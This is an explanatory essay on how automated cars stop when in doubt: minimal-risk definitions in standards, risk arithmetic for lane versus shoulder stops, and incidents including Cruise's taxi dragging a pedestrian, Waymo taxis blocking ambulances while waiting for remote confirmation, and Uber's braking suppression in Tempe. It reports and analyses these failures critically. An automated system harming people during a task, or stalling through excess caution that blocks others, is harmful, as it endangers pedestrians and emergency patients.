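The last step is releasing the car to drive again. According to Kröger and Brettin, the ISO standard always requires a human to interact with the system first. EU rules require confirmation that the cause of the stop has gone, which may come from the system's own checks, an operator, or both. A car that stopped for fog could apparently drive off by itself once the fog cleared under the EU rules, but would need a person's involvement under the ISO standard.

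### Least risk and acceptable risk

The ISO standard takes its definition of a minimal risk condition from SAE J3016, the vocabulary that also defines the six levels of automation. The term means "a stable, stopped condition" that a user or the automated system may bring the vehicle to after the fallback, "in order to reduce the risk of a crash", when the trip "cannot or should not be continued". Despite the name, the remaining risk may still be high, because the definition only requires that the stop be intended to reduce it.

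In January 2020, BSI, the British standards body, defined a minimal risk condition as one in which the likelihood of a collision "is minimised". By June, version 2.0 of BSI's *Minimal risk condition* (2020) defined the condition's purpose as only reducing the risk of a crash.

Even a state that really does have the lowest available risk may not be safe. Brettin, Salem and colleagues (2026), in *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability*, explain this with definitions from Stolte and colleagues, who call a state safe if the system "does not pose an unreasonable risk" in it. Choosing the lowest risk is a comparison between the stops a car can reach, while safety is a comparison with an outside standard:

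- minimal risk: no stop that the car can reach has a lower risk
- safe: the risk is no higher than the level society accepts

Suppose a car breaks down on a long bridge with no shoulder. It can stop in the middle of its lane at a risk of 9 units or close to the barrier at a risk of 7, and the accepted level is 3. Software that stops near the barrier has made the best choice available, but the risk to the car and its passengers is still more than twice the accepted level.

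The manoeuvre can be unsafe too. Brettin and some of his co-authors had earlier simulated a remotely driven car that loses its connection on an urban road and brakes in a straight line with another vehicle behind it. They varied how hard the car braked and how quickly the following driver reacted, and concluded that on their assumptions this fallback was unsafe. In the 2026 paper, Brettin and colleagues argue that nobody should call a manoeuvre "minimal risk" if the vehicle performs it without analysing its surroundings. Such a vehicle might still stop in a good place, but only by chance.

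Bryant Walker Smith, writing for the Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2022), objects that the J3016 definition also makes it too easy for a badly designed system to succeed. What counts as minimal risk depends partly on what the automated system can still do. Smith suggests splitting the term in two. The attainable condition is the best state the car can reach given all its limitations, including those of the automated system. The expected condition is the state the car should reach given the rest of the vehicle and the surroundings, regardless of the automated system's limitations.

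If a car's driveshaft breaks in heavy traffic, no system could get it to the shoulder, so stopping in the lane with the hazard lights on is both the attainable and the expected condition. The same is true when a blizzard blocks a narrow road. But if a collision with a deer destroys the sensors that the car needs to check the next lane, stopping in the lane is the attainable condition but not the expected one. The car could physically reach the shoulder, so the expected condition is a stop there, and the automated system has failed.

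Smith argues that without this distinction, the line between Level 3 and Level 4 disappears. If the condition a Level 4 car must reach by itself is whatever the car can manage, a car that can only stop in its lane always qualifies as Level 4, even though such cars have long been the standard example of Level 3. As a minimum, Smith would have a car stop outside active traffic lanes unless the surroundings or a fault elsewhere in the vehicle prevents it.

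Smith admits it is hard to say where the automated system ends and the rest of the vehicle begins. A brake actuator, for example, could belong to either. The proposal is still a clear improvement, because a company could no longer lower the standard by fitting fewer sensors. But it wouldn't make every expected stop safe. A car with a broken driveshaft in fast traffic would satisfy Smith's definition and could still exceed the accepted level of risk.

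Smith had earlier proposed ranking stopping places, from an active traffic lane, through narrow and wide shoulders, to a car park or the front of a hospital emergency department. The ranking has to depend on why the car is stopping, because a hospital is the right place for a passenger having a heart attack but not for a car with a flat battery.

In *Minimal Risk Condition for Safety Assurance of Automated Driving Systems* (2021), Gyllenhammar, Brännström and colleagues also argue for a hierarchy, to cope with different kinds of damage to the system. Kröger and Brettin report that the team judges whether a stopped state is acceptable by how often cars end up in it, how risky the position is and how quickly somebody resolves it. Stopping on a bridge might be tolerable if it happens once in a car's lifetime, but not if it happens every week.

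### "Mitigated" instead of "minimal"

The UN texts of 2026 use the term "mitigated risk condition". According to GlobalAutoRegs, a website that summarises UN papers on vehicle rules, amendments from May 2026 replaced "minimal risk manoeuvre" with "fallback to a mitigated risk condition" in a table in each of the two draft rules. The summaries give no reason for the change.

UNECE's *FRAV status report* (2020) explains that a UN expert group described the manoeuvre as "minimal" rather than "minimum" risk because it responds to road conditions and the best available solutions. "Mitigated" seems to be the better word, because it implies only that the stop has reduced the risk, which is all that the J3016 definition requires.

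UNECE's proposed *ADS guidance and interpretation document* explains that the rules set out when a car must reach the newly named condition, but not how it should do so or what the end state should be. Under the proposed guidance, the car should be fully stationary with its parking brake on, and it might use its hazard lights. It could stop in its lane, on the shoulder, off the motorway or in the nearest parking space. The proposal omits a paragraph from an earlier version. Experts in the drafting group had recommended postponing some of the explanation because they hadn't fully explored how the fallback would differ between the two classes of automated feature in the rules.

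This openness makes it harder for regulators to learn from experience. Manufacturers have to report when a car needed to reach a mitigated risk condition but failed to. In *ADS*, a proposal to revise this requirement, SAE (2026) noted that the draft didn't require a report when the car reached the condition but in an unsafe place, or when conflicts occurred during the stop. The draft also didn't define an unsafe place to stop, so a car standing just beyond a blind bend could count as a success. To find out how often that happens, regulators would need to ask for the location of every stop, not just the number of failures.

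### Leaving the stopped state

Most rules and research on these stops cover only what happens until the car has stopped. Kröger and Brettin think this leaves out a large part of the problem, because somebody then has to decide what to do with a car that may be standing in a dangerous place.

They find several gaps in the rules. The EU text states when a car may leave the stopped state but leaves the procedure for getting it back into traffic to the manufacturer's manual. There are no instructions for taking the car off the road if the cause of the stop persists. The rules also don't cover partial faults, such as the loss of the backup power supply in a car that still drives normally. Such a car could probably reach a garage, but a second fault on the way might leave it unable to steer or brake.

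Under German and Swiss rules, the automated system proposes a manoeuvre for rejoining the traffic, and a remote operator checks and accepts it. In Germany, the operator must suggest an alternative if the car requests one. In Switzerland, only a driver at the scene may move the car if the system can't.

Kröger and Brettin drew "scenario trees" for five of their 27 reasons to see what operators would face. They did this in two brainstorming sessions with up to eight participants. Each tree starts with a cause, such as a failure of the car's power supply, and branches at a series of yes-or-no questions about what still works and what is possible. Each path ends in an outcome, such as a return to normal driving or removal to a garage.

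In most of the cases the researchers examined, the car could begin the manoeuvre safely and come to a stop. In some, it would have kept driving in conditions that broke traffic rules or exceeded its design limits, so they asked whether someone outside the car needs to monitor it continuously. Many scenarios ended with the car temporarily returning to traffic, sometimes with part of its automated system still faulty, because that was less risky than leaving it where it was.

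The trees are useful for finding situations that designers and regulators have overlooked. But their branches have no probabilities, so the trees don't show how often a car would fail to stop or would have to rejoin traffic with a fault. The finding that most cases ended in a proper stop covers only the scenarios that the participants thought of, not stops on real roads.

The hardest decision is whether to leave a stopped car where it is. Kröger and Brettin consider the decision especially urgent when the car is in a motorway lane, because other vehicles approach so fast. An operator might try to move it slowly to the shoulder, but the connection could drop halfway, leaving it across two lanes. The original fault could also make it swerve into faster traffic, and other drivers who see it stopped might not expect it to move. A car on the hard shoulder is usually at less risk. Even if the fault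 has gone, the operator may decide that pulling out into fast traffic is more dangerous than staying there. In towns, the difference in speed is smaller and drivers are more used to stopped cars, so operators have more time.

Sometimes a stopped car is too dangerous either to leave where it is or to move. Kröger and Brettin suggest that if nobody could get it out of such a position, designers should ask whether it ought to stop there at all. It might go a little further, at reduced speed, to somewhere better. Or its ODD might exclude the road, even if the car can drive along it well.

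### Driving only where the car can stop

Brettin and colleagues apply this last idea to cars with a remote driver. In their example, an automated car reaches a construction site outside its ODD. A remote operator guides the car through and hands back control at the other end. If the connection degrades while the car is still in the site, the operator can't control it properly, and the automated system can't perform a proper MRM because the car is outside its ODD. The car might hit a construction worker, or brake as hard as possible and be hit from behind.

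J3016 doesn't address this case directly. It requires a fallback when a car leaves its ODD, but this car left its ODD before the connection failed. It places a lost connection to a remote driver under the failure mitigation strategy. Its example of that strategy is a stop in the lane, which doesn't count as reaching a minimal risk condition.

Companies now decide where remotely driven vehicles may go mainly by the quality of the mobile network. Brettin and colleagues consider this a poor basis for a safety case because a reliable enough connection is almost impossible to guarantee. They propose allowing these vehicles only where an onboard system, designed solely for this purpose, could bring them to an adequate minimal risk condition without the operator. The same test would set the limits for the automated driving system.

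The proposal would change which roads are open to these vehicles. A long single-lane tunnel might be off limits even with a perfect signal, because a car that stopped there would have nowhere to pull over. A wide street with patchy coverage might be acceptable if the car didn't have to stop so often that it became a nuisance. That seems right, because a company can inspect a road for stopping places in advance but can't promise that a radio link will never fail.

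The rule would protect other road users from a stranded vehicle, but it could also leave some people without transport. Narrow rural roads often have no shoulder, so people who live along them might get no service, and some may have nobody to drive them instead. The company would also need a figure for "adequate", and a stricter figure would exclude more roads.

### Lane or shoulder

Suppose a car on a motorway has a fault and can either stop in its lane or limp across to the shoulder. A simple way to compare them is:

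total risk = risk of the manoeuvre + risk per minute × minutes stopped

Stopping in the lane is easy but leaves the car in a dangerous place. Suppose it carries 1 unit of risk, plus 2 for every minute the car stands there. Driving to the shoulder carries 15 units because the faulty car must cross other lanes, but waiting there adds only 0.2 a minute. These figures are invented, and a constant risk per minute is a simplification, since traffic may thin out or fog may set in.

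| Minutes until recovery | Stop in lane | Limp to shoulder |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 11 | 16 |
| 10 | 21 | 17 |
| 30 | 61 | 21 |

The totals are equal when 1 + 2*t* = 15 + 0.2*t*, where *t* is the number of minutes recovery takes. Solving this gives *t* ≈ 7.8, so driving to the shoulder is better if recovery takes more than about 8 minutes.

The car has to choose before it knows how long recovery will take. If seven stops in ten last 5 minutes and the other three last 40, the average is 15.5 minutes. Stopping in the lane then has an expected risk of 32, compared with about 18 for limping to the shoulder, even though most stops are short enough to favour the lane. A company with enough staff to recover every car within 5 minutes could reasonably program its cars to stop in the lane. The best manoeuvre therefore depends partly on the company's staffing.

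An operator who finds the car already stopped in the lane should count only the time it would still have to wait there. If limping across from a standstill also comes to 15 units, it is worth doing only when the car would otherwise wait at least another 8 minutes or so. A car that has been in the lane for half an hour should therefore stay there if a recovery crew is 3 minutes away.

All of these totals treat a unit of risk as the same whoever bears it. But a car standing in a lane mostly endangers its own passengers and the people in whatever runs into it from behind. A car limping to the shoulder endangers people in the lanes it crosses, such as a motorcyclist who would have passed safely if it had stayed put. Suppose the risks for a 10-minute stop divide like this:

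| Option | Risk to passengers | Risk to others | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop in lane | 16 | 5 | 21 |
| Limp to shoulder | 5 | 12 | 17 |

If the designers count everyone's risk equally, the car should go to the shoulder. If they count other people's risk twice, because the passengers chose to get in and the motorcyclist had no say, the totals become 26 for the lane and 29 for the shoulder, so the car should stay in the lane. The better choice changes from the shoulder to the lane when the weight on other people's risk passes about 1.6. Designers of a harm-comparing car need the same kind of weight, *w*, to decide whether it should swerve. Choosing a stopping place is therefore an ethical tradeoff, even in a car whose makers say it simply stops when in doubt.

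Designers can often reduce the conflict. The 15 units for reaching the shoulder apply if the car has to cross in traffic, but a car that can still see and steer may slow down gradually and wait for a gap. In heavy traffic, or with broken side sensors, it may not find one, and the result then depends on how its designers weighted the motorcyclist's safety against the passengers'.

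## When stopping causes harm

Companies generally program driverless cars to stop when the software can't determine what to do (Fortune, 2025). Four incidents in American cities test whether stopping avoids the ethical question. A stationary car can't run anyone over, and its software doesn't have to compare one person's safety with another's. But in three of the incidents, stopped cars got in other people's way. In the fourth, a car that had already stopped did further damage by moving to a place its software treated as safer.

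### The Cruise crash

On 2 October 2023, an empty driverless taxi hit a woman in central San Francisco, stopped with her underneath it, and then pulled over, dragging her along the road. The taxi belonged to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. Cruise hired the engineering firm Exponent to investigate the technical causes and included a partly redacted copy of Exponent's report in a regulatory filing (Cruise, 2024). In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, Koopman (2024) reconstructs the sequence from this filing, but advises readers to assume that the filing shows Cruise in the best possible light.

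| Seconds from impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| −7.9 | The woman steps on to the crossing against a "Do Not Walk" signal and walks across the taxi's lane |
| −2.9 | A human-driven Nissan hits her in the next lane at 35 km/h |
| −0.78 | She lands in the taxi's lane, about 6.5 metres ahead of it |
| −0.25 | The taxi's software begins to brake and steer |
| 0 | The taxi hits her at 30 km/h |
| 1.78 | The taxi stops |
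| 1.83 | The taxi sets off again |
| 5.8 | The software detects a wheel fault and begins another stop |
| 8.8 | The taxi stops for good |

The taxi's sensors had tracked the woman for more than half a minute. Its software predicted paths for her and the Nissan that were consistent with a collision, but it did not account for the possibility of one. Exponent calculated that the taxi could have avoided hitting her by braking as soon as she landed in its lane, about half a second earlier than it did. Exponent also thought that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit her.

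The taxi drove on because its software misclassified the collision, not because it reacted slowly. Cruise's software chose its response to a collision partly based on which side of the car had made contact, which it inferred from where nearby objects had been just before the impact. At that moment, the lidar detected only the woman's raised leg, which was sticking out towards the next lane, so the software placed her beside the taxi and recorded a side impact.

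After a frontal impact, the taxi would have made an emergency stop. After a side impact, it made a milder "outermost lane stop", meant to reach a minimal risk condition away from moving traffic. The taxi was already in the outermost lane, but because of a labelling error in its map, the software didn't accept the spot as a stopping place. The taxi set off again a twentieth of a second after stopping.

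The taxi dragged the woman about 6 metres at up to 12 km/h. A camera on its left side had her lower legs in view throughout, and the software briefly detected them but didn't identify or track them. The taxi stopped only because one wheel was turning at a different rate from the others, which the software treated as a fault. Otherwise, Koopman notes, it might have gone on for 30 metres.

According to the report in the Cruise filing, the software's trouble recognising the woman as a person did not affect what the taxi did after hitting her. When selecting a response, the software treated everything except vehicles and other large objects as a possible pedestrian. Without information about where she was, a rule that valued people above property would therefore have led to the same manoeuvre.

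### What a different rule would have done

Koopman recommends that after a collision a car should not move until its software has located everyone nearby, including anyone underneath. It should also wait briefly for remote assistance, even if it blocks traffic. Cruise's remote staff connected to the taxi within five seconds of the impact, when it was already pulling over. One of them had seen the woman land on the bonnet.

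Under this rule, the taxi would still have hit the woman and run over her with its front wheel. But it would have stayed where it first stopped, and the remote staff would have had time to keep it there. Exponent expected that a human driver would have noticed the impact and investigated before driving on.

The drawback is a blocked lane after every collision, including minor ones. Robotaxi Tracker's *CPUC Quarterly Reports* gives a rate of 7.1 collisions per 100,000 trips for Waymo in California in the last quarter of 2025. Waymo completed about 3.7 million trips that quarter, so it had roughly 264 collisions. If each one blocked a lane for an extra five minutes, the statewide total would be 22 hours in three months. False alarms would add to this, but the delay still seems minor compared with the harm of dragging someone.

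Koopman suggests that Cruise might have chosen otherwise because it had faced heavy criticism for stranded taxis that blocked San Francisco's streets, so a car that cleared the lane quickly would have looked like an improvement. The woman was harmed most, because the dragging made her injuries much worse. California also suspended Cruise's permits, and the company recalled 950 vehicles and cut 24% of its workforce. Koopman attributes the shutdown mainly to Cruise's failure to tell regulators plainly about the dragging.

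### Dark traffic lights in San Francisco

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electricity substation cut the power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo designs its taxis to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. But a taxi may also ask remote staff to confirm that it is safe to go, and it then waits for an answer. Waymo (2026) told California's regulator that this caused no notable problems for the first few hours. At about 5 pm, requests began to arrive faster than staff could answer them, and some taxis sat waiting at dark junctions. Waymo suspended its service about an hour later.

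Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo taxis drove in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more that met the regulator's definition of a "stoppage event", in which a car can't proceed without outside help. After more than 96% of these stops, the taxi drove on by itself. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) gives the number of stops as the number of taxis when it refers to more than 1,500 confused robotaxis.

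Waymo points out that some of the stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion. Its *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) adds that the company's taxis successfully crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. Even if every long stop had happened at a dark signal, there would have been at most about 23 long stops for every 100 successful crossings.

Much of the disruption affected people outside the taxis. According to SFCTA, the county's transport authority, Waymo cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes. They also blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire that had caused the power cut. KQED reports that an emergency dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold with Waymo's hotline. Staff or tow trucks had to retrieve 62 taxis, and first responders moved two more.

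San Francisco's transport agency, SFMTA, told the regulator that the city's records can't give a comprehensive view of how the taxis affected emergency services. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Smith writes that first responders in cities such as San Francisco and Austin are "effectively subsidizing" automated vehicles. Smith also sees the jams as further support for the proposal that a car should normally stop outside live traffic lanes.

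Waymo says it introduced the confirmation checks "out of an abundance of caution" early in its deployment. When staff answered within seconds, a check caused little delay and might have caught a rare mistake, but once answers took many minutes, the waiting taxis blocked the junction. Waymo can now mark an area as blacked out, so that taxis there request help less often. According to Axios' *Robotaxi operators learn from stumbles* (2026), the lesson from the power cut was that a car should sometimes proceed without an answer where "that extra level of conservatism is no longer appropriate".

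### An ambulance in Austin and a flood in the Bay Area

Early on 1 March 2026, a gunman killed three people and injured 15 in a nightlife district in Austin, Texas. *Waymo robotaxi blocks EMS responding to Austin mass shooting* (Axios, 2026) reports that a Waymo taxi blocked an ambulance while on its way to pick up a passenger nearby. According to The Austin Chronicle, city officials later testified that the taxi stopped in the middle of the street about eight minutes after the first emergency call and that the ambulance took another route. A video described by The Texas Tribune (2026) shows that a police officer moved the taxi within two minutes of arriving.

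Minutes later, firefighters found four or five more Waymo taxis lined up at a junction on the route they had set up for ambulances, with ambulances waiting behind them. Officers tried for several minutes to wave the taxis on, but the taxis moved only after responders contacted Waymo's remote staff.

The head of the local ambulance service told CBS News that crews had reached the scene within 57 seconds. The Austin Chronicle reports that city officials found the first blockage didn't affect patient care, but that finding doesn't cover the later queue. Emergency crews lost time they could have spent on the injured, who bore the risk of any delay.

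It isn't clear that the first taxi was making a cautious stop. *When Stopping Fails* (Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues, 2026) treats it as an example of a failed fallback, but Waymo told CBS News that the taxi had immediately begun a U-turn to clear the way. If so, it was blocking the street while turning to get out of the way, and a rule against stopping wouldn't have helped.

In the most recent incident, on 18 November 2026, heavy rain flooded streets in San Francisco. According to The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service*, a summary of press reports, one Waymo taxi blocked traffic at a flooded junction and another was out of action on a different street. Waymo had tracked the storm and reduced its fleet in advance. It paused its Bay Area service at about 11 am, and the service was still off at 3 pm.

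The stalled taxis caused problems for other drivers and any passengers on board. This incident is weaker evidence about stopping rules than the power cut, because it is unclear whether the taxis stopped as a precaution or because the water had disabled them. But pausing a whole service is also a way of stopping when unsure. The pause kept more taxis out of the water, while people who had planned to use one had to find another way to travel in a storm. Some probably went by ordinary car, which is more dangerous per mile if Waymo's crash figures are right.

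### Sorting the failures

Tandon and colleagues list 11 reported incidents and sort them by the part of the driving system they hold responsible. Seven incidents involve two parts, so the numbers below add up to 18.

| Part of the system | Incidents | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | 5 | A food-delivery robot blocked a fire engine (2025) |
| Planning | 6 | Taxis that pulled over in severe weather in Austin partly blocked traffic, including a ramp (2024) |
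| Control | 7 | About ten taxis stopped at once in narrow San Francisco streets and couldn't clear the road (2023) |

The categories are loose. The ten stranded taxis count as a control failure, but nothing in the account suggests that their steering or brakes had failed. Some of the incidents listed under "AV stopping incidents" have little to do with stopping. One car drove at night without headlights, one drove away from police officers, and others drove through emergency scenes and into fallen wires.

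The power cut, which Tandon and colleagues discuss outside the list, fits none of the categories well. Waymo's taxis could recognise dark signals and had a suitable rule for crossing them. They waited because the company had set them to check with remote staff first and didn't have enough staff to answer. Sorting incidents by software component makes them look like engineering faults and hides that somebody chose the waiting rule. Tandon and colleagues recommend cars that can interpret gestures and spoken instructions, which might have helped at the junction in Austin but wouldn't have shortened the queue for Waymo's remote staff.

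Such a list also cannot show how often cars stop badly. It includes only incidents that a journalist, official or court recorded, and it does not count total trips or the stops that caused no trouble.

### How often fleets stop badly

California comes closest to publishing a rate. The CPUC, the state's regulator of paid rides, requires robotaxi companies above a minimum size to report their stoppage events every quarter, according to its page *AV Program Quarterly Reporting*. But Waymo claims confidentiality for parts of its reports, which are blacked out in the public versions. It first claimed confidentiality for the number of stops during the power cut too, then chose to release it.

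More is public about Zoox, a smaller robotaxi company. *Reported vehicle IDs*, Platform Aeronaut's index of the California filings, lists 935 stoppage records and 50,433 trips for Zoox's driverless taxis in the second quarter of 2026, or about one long stop for every 54 trips. This rate is rough because some stops may have happened between trips. The count also doesn't distinguish a taxi blocking a fire station from one waiting harmlessly at the kerb.

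Austin also keeps a public tally, which reached 248 incidents between 2023 and spring 2026, according to The Austin Chronicle. The incidents include collisions and near misses as well as stalled cars, and nobody has independently verified them. None of these figures comes with a comparable figure for human drivers, who also double-park, break down and freeze at dark junctions.

Crash records are much better. Figures from Waymo for five urban areas up to June 2026 cover about 271 million miles (437 million km) of driverless travel. The company publishes the number of crashes avoided and the percentage reduction, and together these give approximate totals:

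| Type of crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo taxis | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or worse | 58 | 3 | 55 fewer (95%) |
| Airbag deployed | 435 | 78 | 357 fewer (82%) |

The previous edition, Waymo's *From the road* (2026), gives almost the same percentages for a shorter distance. Caution probably explains part of the difference, but the totals don't separate its effect from those of good sensors, quick reactions and the absence of drunk or tired drivers.

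These figures leave out most of the harm that a bad stop can do. They count every crash involving a Waymo taxi, whoever was at fault, including those in which a driver runs into the back of a stopped one. But they omit crashes between other cars swerving around the taxi, and harm to a patient whose ambulance arrives 40 minutes late.

Even so, Waymo's stops would cancel out the benefit only if they had caused about 55 serious injuries that the crash figures miss. There are no confirmed cases of such injuries in the reports of the power cut, the shooting and the flood, though San Francisco's records are too patchy to rule them out. Waymo's taxis have very probably prevented more harm than their stops have caused. That's a good reason to allow them on the road, but it doesn't excuse the bad stops, because a taxi could drive just as carefully and wait somewhere better.

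### A default is a choice

An engineer who writes "if unsure, stop" is still choosing between people, once and in advance, for every street where the car will drive. Waymo's confirmation check protected people whom a taxi might have hit at a dark junction, but it held up everyone behind the taxi. Cruise's pull-over rule protected the flow of traffic and anyone who might have run into a stationary taxi, but it endangered a person lying in the taxi's path. Both companies could have chosen differently, and Waymo began to within days.

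Blocking a rescue is much closer to causing harm than to failing to prevent it. The patient in the delayed ambulance needed nothing from Waymo except a clear road, which its stopped car was blocking. This is a reply to anyone who might argue, following Foot, that a stopped car only fails to help people, which is less serious than injuring them.

People who favour simple defaults can accept all of this and still argue that a fixed rule, even one that sometimes hurts people, may do better than software that judges each case. People can learn a fixed rule, so a firefighter could crawl under a taxi knowing that it won't move until somebody releases it. A simple rule can also do less harm than software that is nearly always right.

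Suppose that 5 in every 1,000 collisions leave a person trapped under the car. One fleet always stays put after a collision, so it blocks 1,000 lanes. Another fleet uses software that detects four of the five trapped people, so its cars stay put those four times and pull over the other 996. The software makes the right decision 999 times, but in the remaining case the car drags a person along the road. Always staying put is better if dragging one person is worse than blocking 996 more lanes for a few minutes. Most people would probably say that it is, though they might hesitate if some of those lanes led to a hospital. The numbers are invented, but any company choosing between the two designs has to make this comparison.

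The Cruise crash supports the case for simple rules, because the taxi's software assessed the individual collision and got it wrong. The power cut weakens that case. Waymo's taxis had a workable rule for dark signals and used it thousands of times that day, but the extra instruction to wait for an answer caused the harm.

Defaults can handle both cases if they depend on facts that a car can establish reliably. Software can detect that the car has hit something, or has been waiting for two minutes, far more easily than it can locate a hidden person. A taxi could stay still after any collision with something that might be a person. At a dark junction, it could wait two minutes for an answer and then take its turn. Both rules would be as predictable as "if unsure, stop", and the time limit would cap the delay for the people behind.

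Under its revised approach, Waymo accepts a little more risk at dark junctions to keep streets clearer. That tradeoff may well be right, but Cruise may have made a similar one after people complained about its stranded taxis, and Waymo did not give the regulator an estimate of the added risk.

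## Handing the decision to a person

The taxis stuck at San Francisco's dark junctions were waiting for a person to clear them to go. Handing the decision to a person seems the simplest way to keep moral decisions out of software. That person could be a driver in the car, an operator at a remote centre, or a police officer or road worker with authority over the road.

### Ten seconds to take over

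*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) sets out in detail how a car should hand control to its driver. It covers automated lane-keeping systems, which drive at up to 130 km/h on roads that exclude pedestrians and cyclists and physically separate opposing traffic. The driver can do other things while the system drives but has to stay available to take over.

The system checks for signs that the driver is available, such as blinking, head movements or use of the controls. If it doesn't detect at least two of these signs within 30 seconds, it warns the driver, and if the warning continues for 15 seconds, it issues a takeover request. It also issues one if the driver unbuckles the seat belt or leaves the seat for more than a second.

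| Seconds after the request | What happens if the driver doesn't respond |
|---|---|
| 0 | The car gives a visual warning with a sound or vibration, and shuts off entertainment on its screens |
| 4 at the latest | The warning becomes stronger and includes vibration |
| 10 at the earliest | The car begins a minimal risk manoeuvre, normally braking at no more than 4 metres per second squared |
| About 19 | The car comes to a stop, if it was doing 130 km/h |

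The car keeps driving for ten seconds after asking the person to take over, unless a severe fault forces it to begin stopping at once. At 130 km/h, it covers about 360 metres in that time and needs about another 160 metres to stop. At that speed, it must therefore ask more than half a kilometre before an event it knows about in advance, such as its motorway exit, so that it can stop before getting there if nobody responds. This is easy enough when the exit is on a map.

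A crash leaves far less time. The regulation treats a collision risk as imminent if the car can't avoid it by braking at less than 5 metres per second squared. At 130 km/h, that means any stationary obstacle closer than about 130 metres, a distance the car would cover in 3.6 seconds. The system then has to brake or swerve itself, and it may delay handing over control until the danger has passed.

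The regulation lists a load falling from a lorry as an unplanned event that requires a takeover request, and something similar happened to the taxi that hit the steel pipes. The car has to alert the driver as soon as it detects the load. But a driver who needed three seconds to respond would have taken over after the taxi had hit the pipes, so the software has to deal with a crash dilemma even in a car with a driver.

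### How quickly people respond

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 experiments on how long people take to resume control. The time ran from the request to take over, or from the appearance of a hazard, until the driver braked, steered or pressed a button. Average times varied widely between experiments. In one, people braked 0.87 seconds after a bright red stop sign appeared, while in another, where the car counted down from 60 seconds, they took 19.8 seconds.

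An earlier review of 25 studies, which Zhang and colleagues summarise, put the mean at about 3 seconds. It also found that people take longer when they have longer:

| Time available | Mean takeover time |
|---|---|
| 3 seconds | 1.14 seconds |
| 4 seconds | 2.05 seconds |
| 6 seconds | 2.69 seconds |
| 7 seconds | 3.04 seconds |

The extra time seems to help. Another review found that drivers with more time took over more slowly but drove better afterwards, and that less than 7 seconds wasn't enough for a fully distracted driver. A third concluded that 10 seconds, the time the UN regulation allows, was adequate.

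In Zhang and colleagues' own analysis, people took over faster when the situation was urgent, when they had already taken over in the same experiment, and when the request used sound or vibration. They were slower if they were holding a device or doing something that took their eyes off the road. Age had no consistent effect. A newer review of 51 studies, *Systematic review and meta analysis of take over time from automated driving*, also links alerts to 64.7% shorter takeover times. It associates heavier traffic with faster takeovers, whereas one of the earlier reviews concluded that complex traffic slows people down. Both could be right if drivers in heavy traffic grab the wheel sooner but need longer to work out where to steer.

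These averages don't show how many people would fail to respond in time. *Transition from automated to manual driving* (Martens and Zhang, 2020) points out that individual drivers may take much longer than the mean, and that collisions come from these outliers. Suppose takeover times average 3 seconds with a standard deviation of 2, and follow a lognormal distribution, which has the long tail typical of human reaction times. About one driver in 90 would then need more than ten seconds. If a fleet issued a million takeover requests a year, its cars would have to stop themselves about 11,000 times.

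Martens and Zhang also note that the analysis of 129 studies measured how quickly people took over, not how well. A driver can look up from a film, take hold of the wheel and satisfy the regulation's test of attention without having noticed the motorcyclist alongside. Researchers who measure quality look at things like harsh acceleration, position in the lane and crashes. Their results probably overstate how well drivers take over, because people crash less in simple experiments without distractions. Almost all the takeover studies also used simulators, where nobody can get hurt and participants know something is likely to happen.

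### Bainbridge's ironies

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described a deeper problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which is mainly about industrial plants. Designers automate a job because they think people are unreliable, then leave people the tasks they couldn't automate, which are often the hardest. The operator has to step in when something unusual has gone wrong, using skills that have faded because the machine normally does the work. Bainbridge also cited research showing that even highly motivated people can't keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where almost nothing happens.

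She concluded that the most reliable systems may need the most spending on training, since their operators get so little practice. Airlines put pilots through regular simulator sessions, but nobody requires this of car owners. Zhang and colleagues found that a previous takeover made people faster, which suggests that practice would help, though this only shows an effect within a single experiment. A car could schedule practice handovers on quiet roads, but each one would add a little risk.

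How far Bainbridge's argument applies to cars depends on how much people still drive. Someone who uses automation only on motorways will keep most of their driving skills, but someone whose car drives itself 95% of the time may not. That car will also tend to hand over control in the conditions its designers found most difficult.

### The crash in Tempe

The Uber test car that killed Elaine Herzberg in March 2018 had an operator in the driver's seat whose job was to watch the road and take over in an emergency. *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), a report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), reconstructs the crash.

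| Seconds before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | The radar detects Herzberg pushing a bicycle across the road, and the software classifies her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 2.5 | The software keeps changing its classification between "vehicle", "other" and "bicycle" |
| 1.5 | The software plans to steer around her |
| 1.2 | Steering around her is no longer possible, and the software suppresses braking for one second |
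| 0.2 | An alarm sounds, and the software plans to slow down gradually |
| 0.02 | The operator starts to steer |
| 0 | The car hits Herzberg at 63 km/h |

Each time the software reclassified her, it discarded her previous positions, so it never detected that she was crossing the road. Its designers hadn't allowed for pedestrians crossing outside a marked crosswalk.

Uber had added the one-second suppression because it was worried about false alarms, which could make the car brake violently for no reason. During that second, the software would check the hazard and look for another path, or the operator would take over. But the car didn't alert the operator when the second began. If the danger was still there afterwards, the software would brake hard only if this could prevent the collision, not just to make the impact less severe.

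This was an ethical tradeoff because it protected the car's occupant and people in vehicles behind from needless emergency stops but put people in front of the car at greater risk. When the suppression began, the car was about 22 metres from Herzberg. Braking immediately at 7 metres per second squared, the most the software allowed, would have reduced the impact speed to about 28 km/h. That figure is optimistic because it ignores the time brakes need to build up force and Uber's limit on how sharply braking could increase.

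When Uber's system was driving, it also switched off Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking, because the two systems could have interfered with each other. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's walk with its braking system on, assuming that the sensors worked perfectly. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 16 km/h in the other three.

The operator was looking down for five of the last six seconds before the crash. Her phone records showed that she was streaming a television show, though she told investigators she had been looking at the car's display. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe, and named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause.

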